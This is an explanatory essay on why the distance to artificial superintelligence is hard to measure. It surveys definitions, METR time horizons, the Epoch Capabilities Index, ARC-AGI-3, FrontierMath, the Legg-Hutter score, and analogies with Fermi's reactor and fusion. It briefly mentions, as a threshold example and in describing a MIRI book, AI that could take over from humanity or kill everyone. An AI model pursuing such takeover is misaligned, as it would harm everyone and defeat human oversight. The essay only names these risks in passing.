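# The unknown distance to superintelligence and what it means for timelines

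## The argument from an unknown distance

Artificial superintelligence (ASI) is an AI system that far exceeds human ability across virtually all cognitive tasks. Nobody has publicly shown such a system. Several companies are trying to build one, and researchers' estimates of when they might succeed range from next year to the next century. They disagree partly because forecasters can measure how fast AI is improving, but not how much more it must improve to reach superintelligence. When asked how close we are, forecasters therefore usually give the rate of improvement.

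METR, an organisation that tests AI models, estimates a model's time horizon, which is the length of task, in the working time of a skilled human, that the model completes half the time. In *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?*, a July 2026 episode of the 80,000 Hours podcast, Wiblin reports that the time horizon of the best models doubled every seven months until the middle of 2024 and has doubled about every four months since. He also cites the Epoch Capabilities Index, which the research group Epoch AI computes from about 40 benchmarks (standardised tests for AI models). Progress on that index has been two to three times faster since September 2024 than in the two years before. *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report by Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026), estimates that effective compute, which is computing power multiplied by the gain from more efficient algorithms,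 grows tenfold a year. This is the product, rounded down, of three yearly factors: 1.5 for better hardware, 2.5 for larger spending and 3 for better algorithms.

None of these figures has an agreed endpoint. Even if METR's trend continues perfectly, nobody knows what time horizon would correspond to human-level AI, according to the episode summary of *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong*, a 2026 interview with a senior researcher at Oxford University's AI Governance Initiative. Models repeatedly go from weak to near-perfect performance on a benchmark, and each time there may be one more layer of ability to master, or ten. The best models have also reached the top of METR's measuring range. Wiblin puts them at tasks of 12 to 24 hours, and METR has not managed to write harder standardised tasks quickly enough to say more.

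### Basic terms

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI roughly as capable as a human across most cognitive tasks, but authors differ on which human they mean. Genewein and colleagues mean the median person, while the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo gives his dates for a system at least as good as top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. The choice of standard matters now because it could affect whether existing systems qualify. An article in *Nature* in February 2026 argued that the best ones already do, and Ord, who would set a slightly higher standard, grants that the point is debatable. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of the field, concludes that much of the apparent disagreement about AGI dates comes from differing definitions.

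Some forecasters ask about AI's effects instead of comparing it with humans. They ask when we will have transformative AI, meaning AI powerful enough to change civilisation. *Broad Timelines*, Ord's essay for Forethought's research newsletter, gives three examples: AI that could take over from humanity if it had the wrong goals, AI that has made half of all people permanently unemployable, or AI that has doubled the global rate of technological progress.

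In this literature, a timeline is a probability distribution over the date at which a stated capability arrives. The median is the date by which the forecaster gives arrival a 50% chance, and the 80% interval runs from the date by which that chance is 10% to the date by which it is 90%. Ord's median for transformative AI is 2038, and his 80% interval runs from three years away to a hundred. An endpoint is the value on a measure of progress at which the target counts as reached. For example, someone who decides that an AI with a time horizon of one working month is an AGI has chosen one month as the endpoint.

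### Where superintelligence begins

In *How Long Before Superintelligence?* (1998), the philosopher Nick Bostrom gave an early definition of superintelligence as an intellect "much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field", from creative work in science to wisdom and dealing with other people. He was comparing it with individual brains, and he did not count companies or the scientific community as superintelligences. They can do things no individual can, but they perform much worse than a single brain in many fields. For example, nobody can hold a real-time conversation with the scientific community. His 2014 definition, quoted in the expert survey *Future progress in artificial intelligence* (2025), is an intellect that "greatly exceeds the cognitive performance of humans in virtually all domains of interest", but he did not say by how much.

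Google DeepMind's June 2026 definition, by Genewein and colleagues, is much more demanding. It requires a system that reliably outperforms tens of thousands of well-coordinated, expert-level humans who spend ten years on a single problem. The system must also finish sooner, say in a tenth of the time. The experts may use only the technology and culture available in 2010. Otherwise they could match any superintelligence by first building their own and giving it the task.

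A group of that size is about as large as a specialised research field or a big corporation, which Bostrom left out of his comparison. An AI that easily beats every living mathematician, lawyer and novelist in a one-to-one contest would therefore satisfy the 1998 definition, but it would fail DeepMind's if it would lose to 20,000 mathematicians with a decade to work.

Genewein and colleagues discuss two other places to draw the line. A system at expert level across a broad set of tasks, but not above it, would arguably already be a form of superintelligence. Or superintelligence might begin only when adding a large group of humans to the system no longer improves its results. They use their ten-year bar and decline to fix an exact threshold, partly because intelligence is a continuum on the Legg-Hutter score, the theoretical measure that inspires their account.

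Others have tried to turn the definition into a test. *An Operational Kardashev-Style Scale for Autonomous AI* (2025) proposes a ladder of levels whose top rung is superintelligence. For each family of tasks, the tester takes the AI's average quality, subtracts the average quality of a team of human experts, and divides by the standard error of the difference:

*m* = (*q*<sub>AI</sub> − *q*<sub>experts</sub>) / *σ*

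The AI passes a family if *m* reaches a set value, for example 2, and it must pass every family in the battery. The proposal adds other conditions, including that the system's self-improvement keeps accelerating. This sets a definite threshold that anyone with the battery could check. But *m* measures how confident the tester can be that the AI is better, and a tester with enough tasks can be very confident about a tiny advantage. A system slightly better than the experts would therefore pass this part of the test, whereas Bostrom wanted one that was much smarter. The result also depends on whether the battery fairly samples everything humans do with their minds.

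Superintelligence is a useful concept even though its boundaries are vague. In his essay for Forethought, Ord compares AI progress to hikers climbing a mountain that rises through the clouds, where AGI is the cloud and superintelligence is the clear air above it. The hikers cannot name the minute they entered the cloud, but at some point they were clearly inside it and later clearly above it, and it made sense to pack ropes for the cloud and cameras for the clear air. The concepts are more useful at a distance than near the boundaries. For forecasters, though, the vagueness adds a second unknown, because they must choose a definition of the target and will still not know how much work remains to reach it.

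### The steps of the argument

The reasoning from an unmeasured distance to an unknown date goes like this:

1. No accepted measure covers both today's AI systems and superintelligence.
2. So nobody knows how much of the distance AI has already covered.
3. The arrival date depends on the remaining distance as well as on the speed. So nobody knows the date, however well they measure the speed.
4. From here the argument has two possible conclusions.
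   - Weak form: neither near arrival nor distant arrival can be excluded.
   - Strong form: near arrival and distant arrival are equally likely.

An invented example shows how the third step works. Suppose the best models have a time horizon of 16 hours, and that horizon keeps doubling every four months. If superintelligence required a horizon of one working month, about 160 hours, models would reach it after a little over three doublings, or about 13 months. If it required a horizon equal to all the labour in DeepMind's bar, models would need about 25 doublings, or a little over eight years, because 20,000 experts working 2,000 hours a year for ten years put in 400 million hours. Nobody has shown that either figure is the right endpoint, and a decade of work by a research field may not be the same sort of thing as one very long task.

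The same calculation also limits what the third step can establish. The second endpoint is 2.5 million times the first, yet the date moves by only seven years, because doublings compound. No plausible endpoint on this scale would put arrival fifty years away if the trend held. Anyone who takes the fifty-year case seriously must think the trend will slow, or that superintelligence needs something the time horizon does not capture. Both are quite possible. Genewein and colleagues expect effective compute to keep growing for some years, but say it is impossible to give a definitive answer about how it will translate into new abilities. If each new ability requires exponentially more compute, progress will be slow even if compute grows exponentially.

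The two conclusions in the fourth step are easy to confuse, because "we have no idea when" can express either. The weak form is about what the evidence rules out. The strong form assigns probabilities. It has to compare arrival during the next twelve months with arrival during the fiftieth year from now, because arrival *within* fifty years includes arrival within one year and so cannot be less likely. A forecaster who gives the next twelve months a 3% chance and the fiftieth year a 0.3% chance accepts the weak form and rejects the strong one.

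### What the people who say "nobody knows" conclude

The best-known recent statement of this ignorance comes from Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), whose 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* argues that superintelligence built with present methods would kill everyone. *When is this worrisome sort of AI going to be developed?*, part of the book's online supplement, separates easy calls from hard calls. Leo Szilard could warn the United States in 1939 that nuclear weapons were coming, an easy call for somebody who understood chain reactions, but he could not have said that the first bomb would be ready to test in six years. Yudkowsky and Soares say that they do not make hard calls like that about AI. They write that it may take another ten years, or a breakthrough may come tomorrow.

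They give their reason in another part of the supplement, *But aren't there big obstacles to reaching superintelligence?*, which describes the field as "flying blind". Perhaps no real obstacles remain and minor adjustments to current techniques will be enough, or perhaps important obstacles remain and nobody knows how long researchers will take to overcome them. *A non-review of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"* describes the book's image for this, in which people climb a ladder in the dark. Each rung brings a greater reward, but nobody can see where the ladder ends, and the top rung explodes and kills everyone. The reviewer objects that experience with AI so far does not suggest a single fatal threshold. That objection concerns the danger at the top, so a critic can make it and still agree that the height of the ladder is unknown.

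Yudkowsky and Soares make the weak form of this argument. They warn that not knowing when AI will come is different from knowing that it is a long way off, and that people must act without knowing the date or not act at all. They never say that AI is as likely to arrive tomorrow as ten years from now.

Their institute, MIRI, goes further and gives a rough timeline. *Why expect smarter-than-human AI to be developed any time soon?* states the weak form very clearly, saying that no observation or theory rules out superintelligence within the next year, and none rules out that large language models (the technology behind ChatGPT) could stop improving and leave researchers unsure how to proceed. Yet MIRI also says that it would not be surprised by superintelligence in two or five years and would be surprised if it were still more than twenty years away. The latest remark it quotes dates from October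 2024, so the twenty years end in about the mid-2040s, well before an arrival fifty years from now.

MIRI says the timing is very uncertain, yet it favours an estimate of five years over one of thirty. It acknowledges that it has no formal method for this and is guessing, based on the large improvements of recent years and the money and people now devoted to the problem. Twenty years ago sceptics could point to specific things that AI could not do, such as translation, programming or playing Go. AI can now do all of these, and the remaining gap consists mostly of what MIRI calls "intangibles". Yudkowsky's own guess is that developers need between zero and two more innovations as significant as the transformer, the 2017 design on which modern language models are based.

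That is a shaky estimate of the distance, measured in breakthroughs. MIRI dismisses attempts to match a level of computing power to superintelligence as almost purely speculative, and a critic could say the same about a count of missing breakthroughs. But anyone with even rough evidence will not spread their belief evenly over the next fifty years. Ord reasons similarly towards later dates. In *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong*, he says he cannot rule out transformative AI within nine months, though he thinks a later arrival is more likely. None of these writers states the strong form of the argument.

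Critics dispute different parts of the argument. The Kardashev-style scale is meant to extend to superintelligence, which would contradict the claim that no measure does. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* describes a score that extends only to AGI, with GPT-4 at 27% and GPT-5 at 57%. Forecasters who pick an endpoint and extrapolate towards it deny that an uncertain position leaves the date wide open. The move from the weak form of the argument to the strong one depends on whether ignorance about a distance can justify equal probabilities.

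## What a measure of progress would have to provide

A measure of AI progress can show up to three things: the order of models (whether model A is better than model B), the rate at which the best models are improving, and the remaining distance to a known endpoint. Many measures show only the order, or the order and the rate but not the distance.

The psychologist S. S. Stevens published a classification of scales in 1946 that helps to explain why. An ordinal scale only ranks things. Finishing places in a marathon show that the second runner beat the third, but not whether the gap was one second or ten minutes. An interval scale has equal steps but an arbitrary zero. The rise from 10 to 20 degrees Celsius is the same as the rise from 20 to 30, but 20 degrees is not twice as hot as 10. A ratio scale has equal steps and a true zero, so a road of 20 kilometres is twice as long as one of 10.

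Ranking AI models requires only an ordinal scale, but measuring their rate of progress requires at least an interval scale, because comparing rates means comparing the sizes of steps. Suppose the best models of three successive years score 10, 20 and 30. If the scale is only ordinal, a tester may replace these scores with any others that keep the same order, such as their squares, 100, 400 and 900. The ranking is the same, but steady progress now looks like accelerating progress. So the claim that AI is improving faster than before depends on equal differences in score representing equal amounts of progress, in some sense that matters.

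Measuring the remaining distance requires an interval scale and the endpoint's value on it. Water at 60 degrees Celsius has 40 degrees to go before it boils, and if the kettle heats it by 5 degrees a minute, it will boil in eight minutes. Measuring the *fraction* of the distance covered also requires a true zero or an agreed starting point. The water seems to be 60% of the way to boiling in Celsius but 66% in Fahrenheit, where it is at 140 degrees out of 212.

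A ratio scale does not supply an endpoint either. METR's time horizon, for example, is measured in hours and has a true zero but no agreed endpoint.

### A distance that physicists could measure

In the autumn of 1942, Enrico Fermi's team at the University of Chicago was building the first nuclear reactor, a pile of graphite bricks and uranium. Their measure of progress provided an order, a rate and a distance, and they predicted when the pile could sustain a chain reaction.

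When a uranium nucleus splits, it releases neutrons, and some of these split other nuclei. The multiplication factor *k* is the average number of neutrons in one generation for each neutron in the previous one. If *k* is below 1, the chain reaction dies out. At *k* = 1 the reaction sustains itself, and physicists call the pile critical. A larger pile loses a smaller share of its neutrons through its surface, so *k* rises as the pile grows.

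As the team added layers, they tracked how much the pile multiplied the few neutrons that uranium gives off spontaneously, rather than measuring *k* itself. They left an indium foil near the centre every night and measured its radioactivity, *A*, the next morning (Fermi 1952, *Experimental Production of a Divergent Chain Reaction*). In theory, *A* would become infinite at the critical point, and an approach to infinity is hard to observe, according to the United States Government's *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes (The Smyth Report)*. So the team plotted *R*²/*A*, where *R* is the effective radius of the pile. If the materials could only just sustain a reaction in an infinitely large pile, *A* would grow in proportion to *R*², and the ratio would stay constant. Fermi's materials were better than that, so *A* grew faster than *R*² and the ratio fell towards zero, which it would reach at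 the critical size.

| Layers completed | Activity of the foil, *A* (counts per minute) | *R*²/*A* |
|---|---|---|
| 15 | 42 | 390 |
| 25 | 148 | 270 |
| 36 | 470 | 149 |
| 45 | 1,360 | 70 |
| 51 | 4,400 | 25 |
| 54 | 12,400 | 9.5 |

The curve through these values reaches zero at about layer 56. The team stopped at layer 57, and on 2 December they started the reaction by withdrawing the cadmium strips that absorbed neutrons. With all the strips out, *k* was about 1.0006.

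The prediction improved as the pile grew. A straight line through the readings at layers 25 and 36 reaches zero at about layer 50, six layers too early, while a line through those at layers 51 and 54 reaches it at about layer 56. Crews laid roughly two layers in a twelve-hour shift, so the earlier prediction was off by only about a day and a half. Estimates made before construction were less accurate. The pile became critical at three quarters of the height required by the most cautious estimate, partly because the designers had deliberately left a margin and partly because earlier experiments had underestimated how well the materials multiplied neutrons.

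Fermi could correct these errors because physics fixed the endpoint at *k* = 1 and connected it to something he could measure with a foil. The remaining work was to lay more of the same bricks. AI researchers have plenty of benchmark scores, but they have no theory that connects those scores to superintelligence, and they do not know whether more of the same work will be enough.

### A known endpoint without a date

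Fusion energy shows that knowing the distance to a goal is not enough to predict when it will be reached. In 1957 the physicist John Lawson published a calculation of how hot and dense a plasma must be, and how long it must hold its heat, for a fusion reactor to produce more energy than it uses. Researchers have therefore had a target in physical units for almost seventy years, and they could calculate how far each new machine fell short.

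Fusion researchers' predicted dates still slipped. In 1955 the physicist Homi Bhabha, who chaired the first United Nations conference on the peaceful uses of atomic energy, predicted that somebody would find a way to control fusion within two decades. In December 2022 the National Ignition Facility in California first got more energy out of a fuel capsule than its lasers delivered to the target, but the lasers had drawn about a hundred times as much energy from the grid as the fusion released. No fusion power station supplies a grid today. Plasmas turned out to be unstable in ways the early researchers had not foreseen, and progress was much slower than they had assumed.

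In fusion, the speed of progress was harder to predict than the distance to the goal. Forecasters have good records of recent speed in AI, but fusion gives them reason to doubt that this speed will hold until superintelligence is reached. Knowing exactly what superintelligence requires would improve forecasts, but they could still be wrong by decades.

### A scale that runs to the top

Theorists have defined one scale that covers every possible AI system, including superintelligence. *Universal Intelligence* (Legg and Hutter, 2007) collected definitions of intelligence from psychologists and reduced their common features to "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". An agent here is anything that chooses actions, and an environment is anything that responds to them with observations and rewards. In one example, the agent guesses how many heads two tossed coins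 will show, and wins the coins if it is right. If the coins are fair, it should guess one head every time. If they are biased, an intelligent agent will notice after some rounds and change its guess.

They turned this definition into a formula, now called the Legg-Hutter score:

Υ(*π*) = Σ<sub>*μ*∈*E*</sub> 2<sup>−*K*(*μ*)</sup> *V*<sub>*μ*</sub><sup>*π*</sup>

- Υ(*π*) is the score of the agent *π*.
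- *μ* is a single environment, and *E* is the set of all environments that a computer could simulate and whose rewards never add up to more than 1.
- *V*<sub>*μ*</sub><sup>*π*</sup> is the total reward that the agent can expect in environment *μ*.
- *K*(*μ*) is the Kolmogorov complexity of the environment, which is the length in bits of the shortest computer program that describes it.
- Σ means that the results for all the environments are added together.

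The term 2<sup>−*K*(*μ*)</sup> is the weight of each environment, and it halves with every extra bit of complexity. An environment that takes 10 bits to describe has a weight of about one thousandth, and one that takes 20 bits, about one millionth.

Legg and Hutter gave simple environments more weight for two reasons. First, there are infinitely many environments, so giving them all the same weight would make the sum useless. The second reason is Occam's razor, the rule that one should prefer the simplest explanation that fits the evidence. Somebody who sees 2, 4, 6, 8 expects 10 next, although Legg and Hutter give a more complicated formula that produces the same four numbers and then 58. Under their weights, agents that make the simpler guess score higher on average. A simple environment can still be hard, and a complex one is very easy if it gives the full reward whatever the agent does.

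The score depends heavily on breadth. IBM's chess computer Deep Blue would score very low, because it can play only chess, a fairly complex environment with little weight. A crude program that keeps a table of which actions have worked well would score higher, because it would learn something in a great many simple environments.

The scale also has a maximum, which is the score of AIXI, a theoretical agent Hutter had described earlier. AIXI considers every computable environment that fits what it has observed so far, gives more weight to the simpler ones, and chooses the action with the highest expected reward over the whole future. No agent can achieve a higher weighted total, although others can earn more reward in some environments. The scale therefore runs from a true zero, for an agent that never earns any reward, up to AIXI's score. In theory, the scale could give an order, a rate and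 a distance.

Nobody can compute an agent's exact score on the universal intelligence measure, or build AIXI, because no program can work out the Kolmogorov complexity of every environment. *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (Legg and Veness, 2011) describes the measure as "only asymptotically computable", which means that a calculation can get closer to the true value but never settle it. Legg and Hutter suggested testing agents on a random sample of environments, which would give an estimate, but they could not say where humans belong on the scale. Much of the human brain is specialised for processing information from the senses, and they thought it possible that a person would not score much higher than some machine-learning algorithms. Unless we know where human level is on the scale, we can't use it to measure how far above that level superintelligence is.

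Even the order of two agents can depend on the choice of reference machine, which the theory does not settle. The reference machine is the simple computer that runs the programs, and the length of the shortest program depends on it. Legg and Hutter acknowledge that this choice can affect the ranking, but they expect the effect to be small for highly intelligent systems. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports their attempt to tie intelligence to performance in decisions but rejects the appeal to Occam's razor. Without that appeal, Legg and Hutter's weights lose much of their justification, and other weights could produce a different ranking.

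Genewein and colleagues, who include Legg and Hutter, use the score mainly as a way of thinking and describe their use of it as "not literal". It lets them place human-level AI, superintelligence and AIXI on one continuum, with AIXI as the limit that ever more powerful systems could approach. They want to study superintelligence both by extrapolating from today's systems and by working out what the theory of AIXI implies about the limit. They compare this theory to thermodynamics, which does not immediately yield a design for a modern engine.

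But superintelligence as they define it is somewhere below AIXI, and they do not know how far below. Knowing the maximum helps little in finding that distance, just as an engineer cannot work out from the speed of light how fast a rocket must go to reach orbit. The theory does not provide a rate either. Brute-force approximations of AIXI need very rapidly growing amounts of computing power for steady gains in the score, but better algorithms could do more with the same amount, and nobody knows how much more.

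Genewein and colleagues note that the score rises smoothly with computing power for ideal algorithms, but a real system's abilities may be uneven, far above human level on some tasks and below it on others. They expect the first human-level AGI to be superhuman at many things already. So even if somebody could calculate the score, two systems with the same score might have very different abilities.

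### Whether a single distance exists

Some critics think this unevenness makes the idea of a distance meaningless. Kevin Kelly argues in The Technium's *The Myth of a Superhuman AI* that intelligence is not a single dimension, so "smarter than humans" does not mean anything. He points out that zoologists cannot rank a parrot, a dolphin, a horse, a squirrel and an octopus by intelligence. A squirrel remembers the locations of several thousand acorns for years, which no human can do, but is dim in other ways. Kelly similarly expects many kinds of AI, each better than people at some things. He also thinks engineering always involves trade-offs, so no single system will be better at everything.

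Hernandez-Orallo (2017), in *Warning! Intelligence Not Included*, makes a similar point from research on measurement. He describes intelligence as a conglomerate of behavioural features and says that the animal kingdom has no gold standard for it. Even "human-level" is a doubtful standard, because people differ and increasingly think with the help of technology. Unlike Kelly, he concludes that researchers should build better instruments, because he thinks they cannot get far in judging the dangers of superintelligence without measuring intelligence effectively.

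Kelly's argument is weaker for humans, because people who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others. Psychologists call the common factor *g*, for general intelligence. Legg and Hutter note that *g* is compatible with many separate abilities, since a person can have a high *g* and an especially good musical sense. But the correlation comes from tests on people, and a machine built differently might not show it.

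Even if Kelly is right that there are many dimensions, superintelligence can still be defined as AI that exceeds humans on virtually all of them. A forecaster should then base the date on the slowest necessary ability. If an AI passes human experts at mathematics in one year, at running a company two years later and at a third necessary ability only after twenty years, it meets the definition after twenty years. An average of all the abilities could rise quickly for years while the slowest one barely improved. Kelly's trade-offs would be a more serious problem, because they would mean that no single system ever met the definition. However, Genewein and colleagues count millions of AI instances working together as one system, and such a collective could include different specialists.

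Kelly found no evidence that AI's abilities were growing exponentially, as opposed to the resources that people spend on it. METR's time horizon has since doubled regularly, which is evidence of exponential growth along one dimension but not in intelligence as a whole. Kelly also asks why the limit of intelligence should be far above human level when it might be close to it. Genewein and colleagues think it unlikely that AI would stop near human level, at least when many systems work together, because developers can copy AI systems exactly, speed them up and give them more memory. Those advantages are real, but they do not show how far above human level the limit is.

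A forecaster can also avoid the problem by defining the threshold by AI's effects, as in Toby Ord's example of AI that has doubled the rate of technological progress. Legg and Hutter similarly treat intelligence as the effect of whatever capacities an agent has, including capacities that humans may lack. Kelly's own comparison with physical machines supports this approach. He observes that no single machine can beat an average person at everything the person does physically. Yet machines transformed the world's economies, and historians can roughly date this change without ranking the machines against one another.

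The reply shows that a forecast can have a definite target even if intelligence has many dimensions. It does not establish how far away that target is, because nobody knows which combination of abilities would double the rate of technological progress, or how strong each would have to be.

The Chicago pile had many dimensions too, with several grades of graphite, uranium as both metal and oxide, and the shape of an irregular flattened ball. Fermi could summarise this in one number because physicists knew that only the balance of neutrons mattered. If AI has a comparable critical point, perhaps the level at which it can improve itself without human help, nobody has yet worked out which number to watch or what value it would need to reach.

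## What current measures of AI progress show

### Single benchmarks

Most evidence of AI progress comes from benchmarks, and in 2026 AI models went from failing two of the hardest ones to almost perfect scores within months. One of them is Tier 4 of FrontierMath, the hardest part of a mathematics test that Epoch AI runs. When it launched in July 2025, the best model scored about 5%, according to *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026), an article by the Chinese technology outlet QbitAI. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 still scored below 10% in early 2026. By the middle of the year, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 had reached 88%, according to The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5 outpaces GPT-5.5 by 13 points on FrontierMath's toughest problems*. *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI's September announcement, reports that the new model scored 98%. Epoch AI corrected the problem set in June 2026, so the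 launch score and the latest score come from different versions of the test.

ARC-AGI-3 is a collection of simple computer games without instructions. The player has to find out by trial and error how each game works and what counts as winning. *Announcing ARC-AGI-3*, published on 25 March 2026 by ARC Prize, the foundation that makes the test, reported scores of 100% for humans and 0.26% for the leading AI models. Claude Opus 5 scored 30.2% on 24 July, according to ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026). In September, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% in one set-up and 99.9% in another, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*.

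Both Astra scores come from the same model but differ because of the harness, the software that connects a model to the test. ARC Prize compares models from different companies using its Standard harness, which gives every model the same minimal interface and carries forward only the notes the model saves. The Provider Adapter harness also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and compresses long conversations, using features that OpenAI designed for its own models.

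The test set-up can change which model scores higher. OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol overtook Opus 5 with 38.3%, but only with OpenAI's own settings, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*. Astra scored 17.5% on the Standard harness at low reasoning effort, well below Opus 5's July result.

A benchmark can rank models only if it is neither far too hard nor far too easy for them. OpenAI's first two GPT models would both score 0% on FrontierMath, although the second was much more capable. The rate of progress is even harder to measure with a single benchmark. Scores usually follow an S-shaped curve over time, so the same improvement in a model adds many percentage points in the middle of the range and hardly any near the ends. The best score on the Standard harness rose by about 30 points between March and July and by about 32 between July and September,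 but this does not show that AI progress sped up.

A full score shows only that a model can solve every problem on the test, and the hardest problem limits how much ability the test can detect. An AI that can barely solve every Tier 4 problem and an AI that could settle any open question in mathematics would both score 100%. The score also wouldn't measure whether either AI could run a company.

On ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark made up of unfamiliar games, Astra with the Provider Adapter harness needed fewer moves than the median person on 96% of levels. ARC Prize had tested about 500 members of the public and had expected people to keep learning the games in fewer moves than AI. The result is strong evidence that Astra learns unfamiliar games faster than ordinary people do. But the games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike most of the real world, and ARC Prize said at launch that a full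 score would not prove that a model was an AGI. Bostrom's definition of superintelligence requires AI to be much smarter than the best people in practically every field.

Test makers respond to high scores by writing a harder test, on which models again appear to have far to go. In July, Opus 5 scored 97.5% on the first ARC-AGI test, 90.4% on the second and 30.2% on the third. Each percentage shows only how close the model is to a perfect score on that particular test. ARC Prize is now considering tests of open-ended innovation and of AI that improves itself, on which today's models may again start close to zero.

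### Combining benchmarks into one score

Epoch AI built the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) so that it could compare models over longer periods than any single benchmark covers. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, describe the underlying method, which resembles the way examiners compare students who sat different papers. It has four steps:

1. Collect as many scores as possible. Ho and colleagues used 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, which is fewer than one in five of the possible pairings.
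2. Give every model an unknown ability, *C*. Give every benchmark an unknown difficulty, *D*, and an unknown slope, *α*, which describes how sharply scores rise as ability increases.
3. Predict each score from these numbers:

   score = 1 / (1 + *e*<sup>−*α*(*C* − *D*)</sup>)

A model whose ability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50%, and a more able model should score higher, up to almost 100%. The method adjusts all the abilities, difficulties and slopes together until the predicted scores match the real ones as closely as possible.

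This method can compare models that share no benchmark. Suppose an easy test and a hard test both have a slope of 0.1. Model A scores 50% on the easy test and model B scores 88%, which puts B 20 points above A. On the hard test, B scores 12% and model C scores 50%, which puts C 20 points above B. C is therefore 40 points above A, although A and C never took the same test. In practice the slopes are also unknown, so the method needs many overlapping results.

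The scores alone do not determine the scale's zero or the size of its units. The formula contains only the difference between ability and difficulty, so adding 100 to every ability and difficulty leaves every prediction the same. Doubling them all while halving the slopes also changes nothing. Epoch AI therefore has to choose two fixed points, and its *Methodology* sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. The zero is arbitrary, as on the Celsius scale, so the 20-point gap does not mean that GPT-5 is 15% more capable.

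These are the scores of some leading models:

| Model | Released | ECI |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 125.8 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | June 2024 | 130 |
| o1 | December 2024 | 142.3 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 150 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | November 2025 | 154 |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | 167 |

Astra's score comes from Epoch AI's September 2026 page on the model, and the scores for GPT-4, o1 and Gemini 3 Pro come from Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*. Existing scores can shift slightly whenever Epoch AI adds new results and recalculates.

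Since April 2024, the best score on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) has risen by about 15 points a year, 90% faster than in the two years before. The 17-point rise from GPT-5 to Astra took 13 months, which is close to the same pace. This pace explains why models reach high scores on benchmarks so quickly. On the first ARC-AGI test, a model must gain about 13 ECI points to raise its expected score from 20% to 80%, which the leading models do in less than a year without a sudden leap. On WeirdML, the same rise takes about 35 points, or more than two years.

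The ECI ranks models and estimates how fast they are improving, but the estimated rate needs to be read with care. Ho and colleagues tested their method for detecting accelerations on simulated data, and it falsely detected one in 38% of the cases without an acceleration. The 2024 acceleration is more believable because METR's time horizon also began growing faster that year. Short-term changes are less reliable. Anthropic's own version of the index showed six months' progress in three when the company finished its Mythos model, but growth then returned to its earlier rate. Wiblin suggests that Anthropic had trained an unusually large model earlier than expected from past trends.

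The rate also depends on which gains count as equal. Epoch AI says a ten-point gain should, in theory, be equally impressive anywhere on the scale, but this follows from the curve in the formula, and a different curve could stretch some parts of the scale and compress others. Other measures need not rise in proportion to the index. When Epoch AI launched the index, a five-point gain corresponded to roughly a doubling of METR's time horizon, so steady gains on the index corresponded to exponential growth in the time horizon.

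A single number also hides differences between models and between kinds of work. Ho and colleagues found that Claude models tended to do better on a programming benchmark than their overall ability predicted, and worse on one that uses images. More seriously, the benchmarks favour mathematics and reasoning and leave out much of what people do at work. For example, the company Andon Labs put an AI in charge of a café in Stockholm. It obtained an electricity supplier and hired two baristas, but it also ordered 120 eggs that the café could not cook, and within two months the bank balance had fallen from $18,000 to $2,000. Wiblin points out that nobody can yet measure whether AI is improving faster at such messy work or at the tidy tasks in benchmarks. If AI is improving more slowly at messy work, the ECI overstates how quickly it is approaching superintelligence.

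No ECI value represents superintelligence. The scale has no maximum, and its two fixed points are both AI models, so it does not mark human level either. If the best score keeps rising by 15 points a year, it will reach 200 around the end of 2028, but nobody knows what a model with that score could do. Ho and colleagues acknowledge that even if we knew a future system would be ahead of today's by twice the difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5, we would not know which tasks it could perform.

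Epoch AI could not use today's benchmarks to place a superintelligence on its Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). It gives an ECI only to models with at least four benchmark scores between 10% and 90%, and a superintelligence would presumably score above 90% on nearly all of today's benchmarks. Relaxing the rule would not help much, because a very high ability and an extremely high one fit perfect scores about equally well under the formula. Researchers would first need harder benchmarks on which the system sometimes failed.

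### A percentage of AGI

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) proposes a scale with an endpoint. The paper defines AGI as AI whose thinking is at least as broad and skilled as a well-educated adult's. The scale covers ten broad abilities from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which psychologists developed from more than a century of research on human mental tests. Each ability counts for 10% of the total, and an AI earns its share by succeeding at narrower tasks. Long-term memory storage, for example, includes recalling a grocery list from an earlier conversation.

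| Ability (10% each) | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8% | 9% |
| Reading and writing | 6% | 10% |
| Mathematics | 4% | 10% |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0% | 7% |
| Working memory | 2% | 4% |
| Long-term memory storage | 0% | 0% |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4% | 4% |
| Visual processing | 0% | 4% |
| Auditory processing | 0% | 6% |
| Speed | 3% | 3% |
| **Total** | **27%** | **57%** |

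The newest model the paper scored is GPT-5, which is now more than a year old. People grade the tasks by hand, so anyone could assess a newer model, but different graders might score it differently.

Extrapolating from these totals is an unsafe way to predict when AGI will arrive, because one of the abilities they include, long-term memory storage, did not improve at all between GPT-4 and GPT-5. GPT-5 came out 29 months after GPT-4 and scored 30 points more, so at that pace the remaining 43 points would take about three and a half years, and AGI would arrive in early 2029. But the total cannot pass 90% until memory storage improves, and there is no past progress from which to estimate when that will happen. A new technique might solve the problem next year, or researchers might struggle with it for decades. Hendrycks and colleagues warn that an AI with a total of 90% and no memory storage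 would have a form of amnesia, and they recommend publishing the score for each ability alongside the total.

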